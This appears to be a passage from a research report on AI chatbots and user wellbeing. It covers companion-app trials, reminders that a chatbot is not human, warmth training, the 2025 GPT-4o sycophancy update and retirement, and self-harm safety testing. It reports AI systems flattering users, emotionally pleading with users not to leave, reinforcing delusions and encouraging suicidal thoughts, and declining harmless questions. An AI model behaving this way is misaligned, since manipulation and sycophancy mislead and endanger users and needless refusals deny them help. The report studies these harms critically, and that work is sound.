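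The trial was too small to detect an uncommon harm. With about 78 people in each group, it could reliably detect only average differences of at least nearly half a standard deviation. If one new user in fifty became seriously dependent, the Replika group would have included one or two such people, and its average would barely have changed. The analysis also left out the 28 people who dropped out, though they were split fairly evenly between the groups.

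*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study in which Replika users, who had chosen their companions for themselves, felt closer to them than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. The Replika users had stayed with the app, so the study can't show whether it made them attached or whether people inclined to such attachments kept using it.

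Two other trials that Guingrich and Graziano review leave the question open. In one, people who talked to a chatbot about personal matters for five weeks became more attached to it, but not more dependent, compared with people who used AI and the internet as usual. In the other, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who spent longer on it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The researchers did not assign people to use it for longer, so the loneliness may have come first.

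Reminders could also undermine some of the good that companion chatbots do. De Freitas reports experiments in which talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did. The relief did not build up over a week of daily use.

In the Replika trial, some participants in the control group attributed humanlike states of mind to word games such as Wordle. They presumably knew that the games weren't people, so people can respond to something as if it had a mind while knowing what it is. This supports both the claim that ignorance isn't the problem and Bores's description of how people slip into treating a machine as human.

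In the Replika group, participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had helped their relationships more. A reminder that made Replika seem less human might therefore reduce that benefit. But this is only a correlation between two sets of opinions, and seeing the chatbot as humanlike did not correlate significantly with scores on the separate social health scale.

### Deception, children and delusions

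Reminders have better justifications than preventing dependence. The simplest is that people have a right to know what they are talking to. The Assembly committee describes a mock call from a dermatology office in which a customer service bot agreed to hide from a patient that it was an AI. Such deception is wrong even if it does the patient no harm. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about being an AI, and that the law should prohibit marketing that leaves this unclear.

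Honesty requires a chatbot to state clearly at the start that it is not human and to answer truthfully when asked, but it doesn't obviously require a reminder every three hours for someone who has known this for a year. Repeated reminders are an attempt to change how people feel or behave, and whether they work is an empirical question. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has nonetheless advised developers to build them in.

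The case for repeating reminders is stronger for children. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn't Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 assessment of AI toys by Common Sense Media, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". A small child may forget a notice from the start of a conversation or never have understood it. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) raises a similar concern that companions blur the line between human and artificial interaction for minors. But the state laws treat everyone under 18 alike, even though a 16-year-old on a companion app is probably closer to an adult user than to a toddler with a talking toy.

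Delusions are harder to address with reminders. Dohnány et al. propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other, which strengthens false beliefs and deepens the user's isolation. The notice New York requires may not contradict those beliefs, because someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious, in love with them or sent to guide them can readily agree that it isn't human. Laestadius similarly says that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel it is a bit sentient.

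The Assembly committee reports that a Belgian man who died by suicide had come to believe a chatbot called Eliza was a real person. It also reports that he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence, so he may have known that Eliza was an AI. Contradicting beliefs like his would require a notice that the chatbot is not conscious and has no feelings. That wording is also the most likely to upset lonely users who have no delusions, so one notice may not suit both groups.

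A notice is also weak if the chatbot contradicts it. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such tactics kept people engaged longer. A 15-year-old in California could get a message from the app suggesting a break and then a plea from the companion not to go. Washington requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from contradicting the disclosure that it isn't human. Stopping the pleas seems more likely to reduce overuse than adding a notice, because there is at least experimental evidence that the pleas prolong use.

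The objections to identity reminders mostly don't apply to prompts to take a break. "You've been here for three hours, maybe take a break" doesn't remind a lonely person that their friend isn't real. California and Oregon put both messages in the same notice for minors, so if the notice helps or harms them, it will be difficult to tell which message was responsible.

Companies could find out how the reminders affect users. Laestadius notes that they have the relevant data, and she wants them to share it with researchers and publish the results whatever they are. In New York, a company can't lawfully withhold the reminder from a comparison group, but it can randomly vary the wording, or show it every hour to some users and every three hours to others. California doesn't require repeated reminders for adults, so a company could randomly choose which adult users there get them.

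The laws will allow a rougher comparison. From January 1, 2027, minors in Washington should get hourly reminders without a break prompt, while minors in neighboring Oregon get reminders every three hours with a break prompt. If companies adopt hourly reminders everywhere, as Gluck suggests some may, much of that difference will disappear. The crisis referral counts that all three West Coast laws require companies to disclose won't help much, because they could rise if more users were in distress, if detection had improved, or if more people were using the app.

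## Models trained to be warm, and the withdrawal of warm models

Companies train many assistants to write warmly, and the warm messages a chatbot sends can weaken a reminder every three hours that it isn't human. People like warm replies and come back for more. But experiments show that training a model for warmth can make it less accurate, and that flattering advice makes people less willing to apologize. Withdrawing a warm model also upsets some of its users, though nobody has measured how many it harms.

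### Why training rewards agreement

Like other wellbeing behaviors, warmth can come from training or from the system prompt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a January 2026 prompt change that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

Training AI models to give replies people like is risky because people like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked people to judge AI advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated replies that took the user's side 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". Warmth doesn't require it, since a friend can kindly tell you that you are wrong. But a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user liked the kindness or the agreement,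 so training on thumbs-ups can reinforce both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and pushed them toward impulsive decisions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

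OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

The user trial is the most instructive failure. An A/B test compares users given the new version with users of the old one, normally assigned at random, so it has the same basic design as a randomized trial. But OpenAI measured approval, through ratings, preferences and usage, when training had already pushed the model toward replies that win approval. The comparison therefore couldn't reveal harms that those measures missed.

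OpenAI weighed a few experts' unease against good test results and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

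Neither statement reports what happened to users who took the model's advice. The episode shows that OpenAI's tests missed a bad behavior, but not how much harm that behavior caused.

### Warm models make more mistakes

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its update what warmth training does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

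The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, though the paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points.

The gap in error rates depended on what else the user wrote. It widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

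Retraining in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations with blunt, neutral replies. These cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, which makes warmth a likelier cause of the warm models' errors than retraining itself. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

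The study used short factual questions and a simple training method. A company could reward accuracy alongside warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Whether that would work is unknown. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training did, though one model's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

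### Flattery as failed care

Flattery is harder to spot in advice about a quarrel than in an answer to a medical question, because a quarrel is less likely to have a right answer. To get around this, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

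The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. The affirming model was about as flattering as commercial ones. Afterward, its users rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends, than users of the critical model. The effects were larger when participants only imagined a conflict. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who got criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattery.

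Some of the harm falls on someone who never used the assistant. The user leaves feeling supported, but a friend who deserved an apology doesn't get one, and the user's ratings wouldn't reflect that harm.

The experiments may overstate the effect of flattery. Criticism may have made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been, and without a neutral version, the two effects can't be separated. Some people who discussed their own conflicts may also have been right not to apologize. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because Reddit users had judged the person to be at fault.

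In one experiment, a warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Together with the accuracy study, this suggests that warmth causes harm mainly by changing what a model tells people, and that a friendly tone might be fairly harmless if the content stayed honest. In another experiment, flattery affected participants about equally whether they were told the advice came from an AI or from a person, which is one more reason to doubt that reminding people they are talking to an AI will change much.

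Agreement is more dangerous when the user is seriously ill. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 reported cases in which chatbots contributed to severe harm. In one pattern, a chatbot responded to a user's delusions with empathy and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn the cases into 2,160 invented scenarios. In one scenario, a teenager complains about limits on screen time, and the chatbot shares the resentment and calls the limits unjust. The teenager moves from venting to talking about removing obstacles. A reply that takes the teenager's side could look caring if read on its own.

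Four models then replied to simulated users whose condition worsened in stages, and a model judge rated 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely. This figure is a poor estimate of how often empathy does harm, because it covers every kind of bad reply and the judge rated each one without the preceding conversation. The study also can't show that better replies would have prevented the users' decline, because the decline was part of the design.

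### Four weeks with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer experiment on real people, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a Llama model. Participants chatted with their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

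The versions differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones.

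| Outcome | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points |
| How helpful | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

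The friendly versions lost most of their extra appeal within a month, but people who used them still felt sadder when conversations ended and wanted more AI companionship. A company that collects ratings after a single conversation will therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly model later.

The results for emotional health are unusually precise, making an average benefit or harm of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. But they compare friendly AI with cold AI, so they don't show how people would have fared without either.

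Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependency, which they defined as liking the model less over time while becoming sadder at parting from it. About 23% of participants fit this pattern. They estimate that one more person fits it for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discuss personal matters. The category is the researchers' own and not a diagnosis, and someone who is slightly sadder in week four may not have a problem. Still, attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from neutral to that level.

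Coldness had a downside too. When the study ended, participants could choose to say goodbye to their model, and 44% did. At the coldest setting, 15.8% felt worse afterward, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings.

### Users who lost a model

The best-known withdrawal from a companion app came in 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes a case study in which users experienced the change as the death of their companion and wrote of grief and betrayal. When another app, Soulmate, shut down completely, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others mourned it as dead.

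GPT-4o was a general assistant, but some people reacted to losing it in much the same way. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, traces what happened:

- **August 7, 2025:** OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed access for most users. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying users.
- **September 2025:** OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.
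- **January 29, 2026:** OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- **February 13, 2026:** It did so, after about two weeks' notice.

In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models offered better personalities and controls for warmth. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure also doesn't measure how many people without a subscription would have chosen GPT-4o if they could.

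Lai studied 1,482 English posts under the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others objected mainly to losing the choice of which model to use.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag over eight months and used a language model to classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 29% appealed to users' rights. Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found users who described model changes in the language of bereavement. One user thought transferring their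 companion to GPT-5 would be almost impossible, though they knew others had managed it.

### Had the empathy gone?

Many protesters thought the newer models were colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by giving three OpenAI models the same scripted messages in 14 emotional conversations about situations such as a panic attack, a recent bereavement and a minor who self-harms. They ran each conversation five times per model, and an automated scorer marked the replies out of 10 using clinical criteria.

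| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the differences in crisis detection and advice safety were. In the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 on crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini gave riskier advice, especially about panic attacks, where it scored about two points lower than GPT-4o on safety. The researchers conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handle risk for a loss of empathy.

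The users could still be right. The protesters in August 2025 compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, but the study tested the smaller GPT-5-mini. The researchers also used a system prompt instructing all three models to be warm, which could hide a difference in how warm they are by default. Every model scored close to the maximum for empathy, leaving little room for a difference to appear. A script also can't reproduce the jokes, rhythm and shared history that a user may have built up with a model over a year.

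The crisis detection result is more useful. It is consistent with Transluce's finding that recent models direct users to human support much more often than GPT-4o did. A suicidal user may have been safer after losing GPT-4o, even if they missed it.

### How much the grief proves

The people who post are a small and unusual group. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's much larger collection came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. The posts establish that some people were deeply upset, but the rate of serious distress could be higher or lower than they suggest. People who barely noticed the change had no reason to post, and the most isolated users may not have posted either.

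Distress at losing something doesn't show that it was good for you. In the four-week trial, participants' sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the model, yet the friendly versions had not improved their wellbeing. The Cambridge-Somerville men had also valued a program that probably did them no good. The distress is still a harm caused by the withdrawal, and it shouldn't be dismissed as a sign of unhealthy attachment. A company that trained its model to be likable bears some responsibility for that distress.

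*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that these chatbots relieve loneliness. Withdrawing a warm model may also take away that benefit, which an average across the general population could miss. But people may do better with other options. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had 296 new university students text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or keep a short journal for two weeks. Texting the chatbot did not bring the same benefits as texting the fellow student. Someone who loses a chatbot and texts a classmate instead may therefore end up better off, though a housebound user with nobody to text may not.

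On this evidence, OpenAI was probably right to move people to models that are better at recognizing a crisis. Removing GPT-4o overnight in August 2025 is much harder to defend, because the company could have offered both models for a while. Opt-in changes generally provoke less resistance than forced ones, according to research that Lai reviews.

### A controlled withdrawal

A company that plans to retire a popular model could find out how the loss affects people by randomly staggering the dates when they lose access. Suppose 100,000 people still use the model. The company announces that they will lose access between March and June and promises everyone a month's notice of their own date. It then randomly assigns half to lose the model in March and half in June. Until June, the company can compare the people who lost the model with those who still have it.

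The company would need to ask both groups, with their consent, about loneliness, depression, contact with other people and self-harm. It should email the questions, because people who leave the service in anger or despair will send no more messages for a classifier to flag. The analysis should also include people who quit. If 1% of users would have a serious crisis over three months anyway, a rough calculation suggests that about 2,300 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Detecting a smaller increase would take many more people, but a large company has enough users to do it.

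The same trial could test gentler ways of ending access. Some users could get two weeks' notice and others three months, or some could have access to the old and new models at the same time. The company could let some users carry over their chat history, or offer them a last conversation. A goodbye may not help, since some participants in the four-week trial felt worse after one.

In this design, people who know they will lose the model in June may already be upset in April, which would make the two groups look more alike and the loss look less harmful than it is. Keeping the plan secret would avoid this but deceive people about something they care about.

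Keeping the old model longer is also risky if it is worse at spotting a crisis. An independent board should watch the results and be able to end the delay. Developers should withdraw some models immediately. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update was urging people into impulsive decisions, it was right to remove it within days, without keeping a comparison group on it. Users also had little time to grow attached to that version, and they already knew the one OpenAI restored.

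## How wellbeing behaviors are tested now

Before they release a model, AI companies test how it responds to self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence, and some publish the scores. Clinicians, startups and independent evaluators run similar tests. The companies' scores measure what the model wrote, not what happened to users afterward.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI tests three areas: self-harm, what it calls "mental health" (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania), and "emotional reliance" (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). It defines the harms in each area and asks outside experts to review its definitions and policies. Language models then grade the tested model's replies.

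Some of the test conversations come from difficult exchanges in real use, and the grader looks only at the model's final reply. In a newer set, another model plays a user who reacts to each reply and tries to draw out a bad one, and the grader checks every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, gives the share of replies in the newer set that stayed within policy:

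| Area | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Between June and August, the share of self-harm replies that broke policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI reported that this decline in performance was statistically significant but released the model, saying it had seen no increase in bad replies in tests with real users. The release may have been reasonable, because the simulated users push much harder than most people do. But serious failures are rare in ordinary use, so a live test can easily miss them. The older self-harm test, which grades only final replies, showed almost no change (93.7% and 93.4%), so that test alone would not have revealed the decline.

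It is hard to tell from these scores how many people would get a bad reply. Suppose a test has 100 conversations with ten replies each, and 99 of the 1,000 replies break policy. Those 99 replies could be spread across 99 conversations or all fall in ten.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported gains in conversations where no single message reveals that the user may be in danger. It also reported that the model refused fewer harmless requests, a useful check on whether a model has become safer only by refusing more.

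OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most evaluations have focused on emergencies. It built its new benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to also cover everyday stress and difficult relationships. The benchmark contains 1,215 invented conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). It therefore covers many more situations, but it still doesn't test replies to real people.

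Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies from OpenAI's models in 2025 and found 39 to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. OpenAI announced a larger reduction at the time, of 65 to 80%, but the two figures may not compare the same models or conversations.

Anthropic's mental health tests cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic runs the suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt to see how the model behaves by itself. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. These are the easiest cases, and Anthropic points out that users' intentions are often ambiguous.

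More recently, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on wellbeing tests. Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results on a wider set of safety tests that includes wellbeing, but Anthropic reported that instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests on claude.ai. Testing without the system prompt is good for finding out what training did, but it doesn't measure the replies people get in the app.

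The independent evaluator Transluce tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers in the same way. More than 30 clinical experts helped it define 14 behaviors to look for, and automated judges graded the models. Only half of the 14 behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

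### Simulated patients and model judges

Transluce used 157 simulated patients, which are language models that researchers have told to play someone in distress. The same simulated patient can talk to 77 models, which no real person could do, so differences in the results are easier to attribute to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized data on real conversations to make the patients more realistic.

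Tests that use simulated users are still not realistic enough. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Simulations* that even the most capable models can play users who are too agreeable. A simulated patient also can't get better or worse. If the model playing the patient tends to calm down after a kind reply, kind replies will appear to work in the test, whether or not they calm real people.

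Scores also depend on how hard the simulated patient pushes. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini play therapy clients who try to lead an AI counselor into harmful behavior, such as fostering dependence. If the counselor's behavior wasn't harmful enough, the program revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. It succeeded between 91% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on which of eight models played the counselor. This shows that a persistent search can make all eight models fail, but real clients don't repeat a conversation with new tactics until the counselor causes harm. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results, and a severity of 2 out of 5 was enough to count as a failure.

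Tests on this scale need model judges, because nobody could grade a million messages by hand. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, asked experts to check some of their judge's verdicts. In 83.3% of the cases reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the judge. If the disagreements reflect random errors by the judge, those errors would partly cancel out over thousands of conversations.

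*CounselBench*, which collected 2,000 evaluations from 100 mental health professionals, found that model judges consistently overrated replies and missed safety problems the professionals had noticed. Because the ratings are consistently too high, averaging them doesn't remove the error. The choice of judge can also matter a great deal, as it did in the exposure-therapy study.

VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk, has been checked more carefully. Language models play users who differ in their level of risk and in how they disclose it. Licensed clinicians from Spring Health, a mental health company, independently rated the simulated conversations, and a model judge rated them using the same scoring guide. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Agreement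 with the consensus can be higher because combining several clinicians' ratings evens out their individual differences.

The judge can therefore probably stand in for a clinician who is using that guide, but their agreement doesn't show that following the guide helps anyone. Trauma specialists in the early 1990s might well have agreed on which debriefers had best followed the seven stages, and a good model judge could have reproduced their ratings, even though debriefing doesn't prevent PTSD.

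### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Testing on real conversations avoids the problem of making simulated ones realistic. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, to find out how often someone showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and got no crisis resources. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot.

1. A model judge flagged 800 conversations as possibly risky.
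2. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of them.
3. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed signs of risk in 80.
4. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, which left three failures.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no risk. The same three failures are nearly 4% of the 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed, and 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations.

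All of them also depend on the judge flagging the right conversations. To check this, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the system had classified them. They found signs of risk in six, and in all six the judge had flagged the conversation and Ash had given resources. With only six cases, though, the true failure rate in risky conversations could still be as high as about 46%.

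The audit found cases that a researcher writing tests would be unlikely to think of. One user invented a code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars. The safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in the code.

In one of the three failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but did not give a hotline number. The user left feedback saying that the urge had gone away after the conversation. The relief may have lasted or been brief, and the user might have been safer with the number as well. The audit couldn't measure whether the conversation helped, and counted it as a failure because Ash didn't deliver resources.

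In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the results reassuring. But he added that nobody knows whether the judge missed episodes of self-harm or suicide, and there is little evidence that showing people a crisis number works.

### One-sided scores

The audit's failure rate does not include people who got crisis resources they didn't need, though there were probably some. The classifier alone flagged 456 of the 20,000 conversations, but the random sample suggests that about 200, and almost certainly fewer than 450, contained real signs of risk.

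A test that counts only one kind of mistake can reward a bad model. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations are true crises:

| Model | Crises caught | Crises missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers everybody | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Refers nobody | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Catches 92% of crises, wrongly refers 15% of other users | 9 | 1 | about 149 |

The model that refers everybody misses no crises. Referring nobody avoids all needless referrals and is still the right decision in about 99% of the conversations. The last model misses one crisis but makes about 840 fewer needless referrals than the first. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a referral helps in a crisis and how much harm it does otherwise, which these counts don't measure.

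Published comparisons can have the same problem. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, Stamatis and colleagues found harmful content in 0.4% of Ash's replies, compared with 12 to 44% for three GPT-5 models. But in a separate test, Ash directly answered only about 5% of the suicide questions that clinicians had rated very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. Part of Ash's advantage may therefore come from not answering. A company could defend that in an app for people in distress, but the rates of harmful content alone don't show it.

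Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, measured both kinds of mistake. Most of them work for Sword Health, a company that developed a safety system to run on top of an ordinary model. A small classifier reads each message and the earlier conversation. If it flags a possible risk, a second model checks whether the user is only exaggerating or describing something in the past. If the risk seems real, the system gives the chatbot instructions for handling it.

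The researchers ran 662 simulated conversations with and without the system. Five licensed psychologists graded them without knowing which ones had used the system. They noted whether the chatbot had responded in proportion to the risk, done too little, done too much or ignored the risk, and whether it had kept its rapport with the user.

| Estimated chance | Without the system | With the system |
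|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation, GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Proper escalation, Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Over-escalation, Qwen3.5-27B | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| Good rapport, Qwen3.5-27B | 5.6% | 10.9% |

The system made proper escalation much more common without making the chatbots noticeably colder. GPT-5-chat showed no clear change in over-escalation or rapport, while Qwen's rapport improved but stayed poor. The estimates are rough. For example, GPT-5-chat's chance of escalating properly with the system could be from 69 to 97%.

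Overall, this system detected 92% of risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones, as shown in the last row of the earlier table. Three-quarters of the conversations in the researchers' test were risky, so most alarms were justified. If only 10 of 1,000 users were in crisis, about 9 of 158 alarms would be justified. The justified share would probably be higher in practice, because the safe conversations in the test also came from mental health posts, which are harder to distinguish from a crisis than everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe.

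Part of the improvement was predictable, because the psychologists gave credit for asking about the risk and offering crisis resources, and the system's instructions draw on standard guidelines for doing both. Claude might lose marks on the same scale for following Anthropic's rule against safety assessment questions. The patients were language models, so the psychologists also had to judge rapport on their behalf. Counting both kinds of mistake makes the test fairer, but it still doesn't show which replies help people.

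### Following the user

Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that researchers should measure how users change over time. Over several weeks, someone can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and become more certain of a delusion without the chatbot ever writing anything a grader would flag. Two people can also type similar messages in very different states of mind, and psychiatrists know that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

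The first step would be to score whole conversations turn by turn and check short tests against much longer exchanges. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025. It found that an earlier version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as a conversation about self-harm grew longer, while a newer version's replies stayed desirable more consistently over about 40 turns. That December, Anthropic reported only overall rates for its multi-turn tests, which don't show when in a conversation the failures happened.

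Morrin also wants researchers to ask people, after a short conversation, how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how much they want to keep chatting. The researchers would then follow up on people's sleep and behavior. These measures are still proxies, but they assess the person instead of the text. Persuasion researchers already collect similar data.

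The most ambitious proposal is to ask people to donate their transcripts and consent to having them linked to their health records. Researchers could then see whether patterns in the conversations preceded hospital admissions, medication changes or self-harm. Morrin suggests strict privacy protections because these records are among the most sensitive.

This would be a big improvement on news reports and lawsuits, but linked records can't by themselves show that a chatbot caused an outcome. People whose mental health is getting worse may use a chatbot more, and their transcripts would look alarming even if the chatbot was helping. Researchers would also need transcripts from people who stayed well, or they couldn't tell a warning sign from something that happens in most conversations. And the outreach trial showed that health records can arrive months late and miss self-harm that nobody reports.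 Morrin also suggests supervised experiments in which people use chatbots with different levels of flattery or different ways of ending a conversation. These would be a better test of cause.

### What proxies are good for

Companies have good reasons to keep grading replies. Simulated conversations don't expose people in crisis to an untested model, as Transluce points out, and they are also fast. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August, while the outreach trial followed its patients for 18 months. A trial that long would have ended well after the model it tested was replaced.

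Proxies are also good at catching gross failures. It's clear without health records that a chatbot shouldn't tell a psychotic user that their mother is poisoning them. Even a simple sycophancy test might have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update.

Grading replies helps much less with choices between two sensible replies, such as whether to offer a hotline once or three times, or whether to add a breathing exercise. The online skills program would probably have scored well on any of these tests, because a clinician grading its messages would have had little reason to expect them to increase self-harm.

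## What evidence to require before release

Grading an assistant's replies isn't enough to catch harm like that from the online skills program. Some experts want companies to test caring behaviors the way medical researchers test treatments. Others want companies to release plausible safeguards at once, because people may also die during a delay. A company could also release a new behavior to randomly chosen users first and keep measuring its effects.

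Debriefing is a good case for comparing these positions. Employers adopted it because it seemed plausible, and trials later found that a single session doesn't prevent PTSD.

### Proof first

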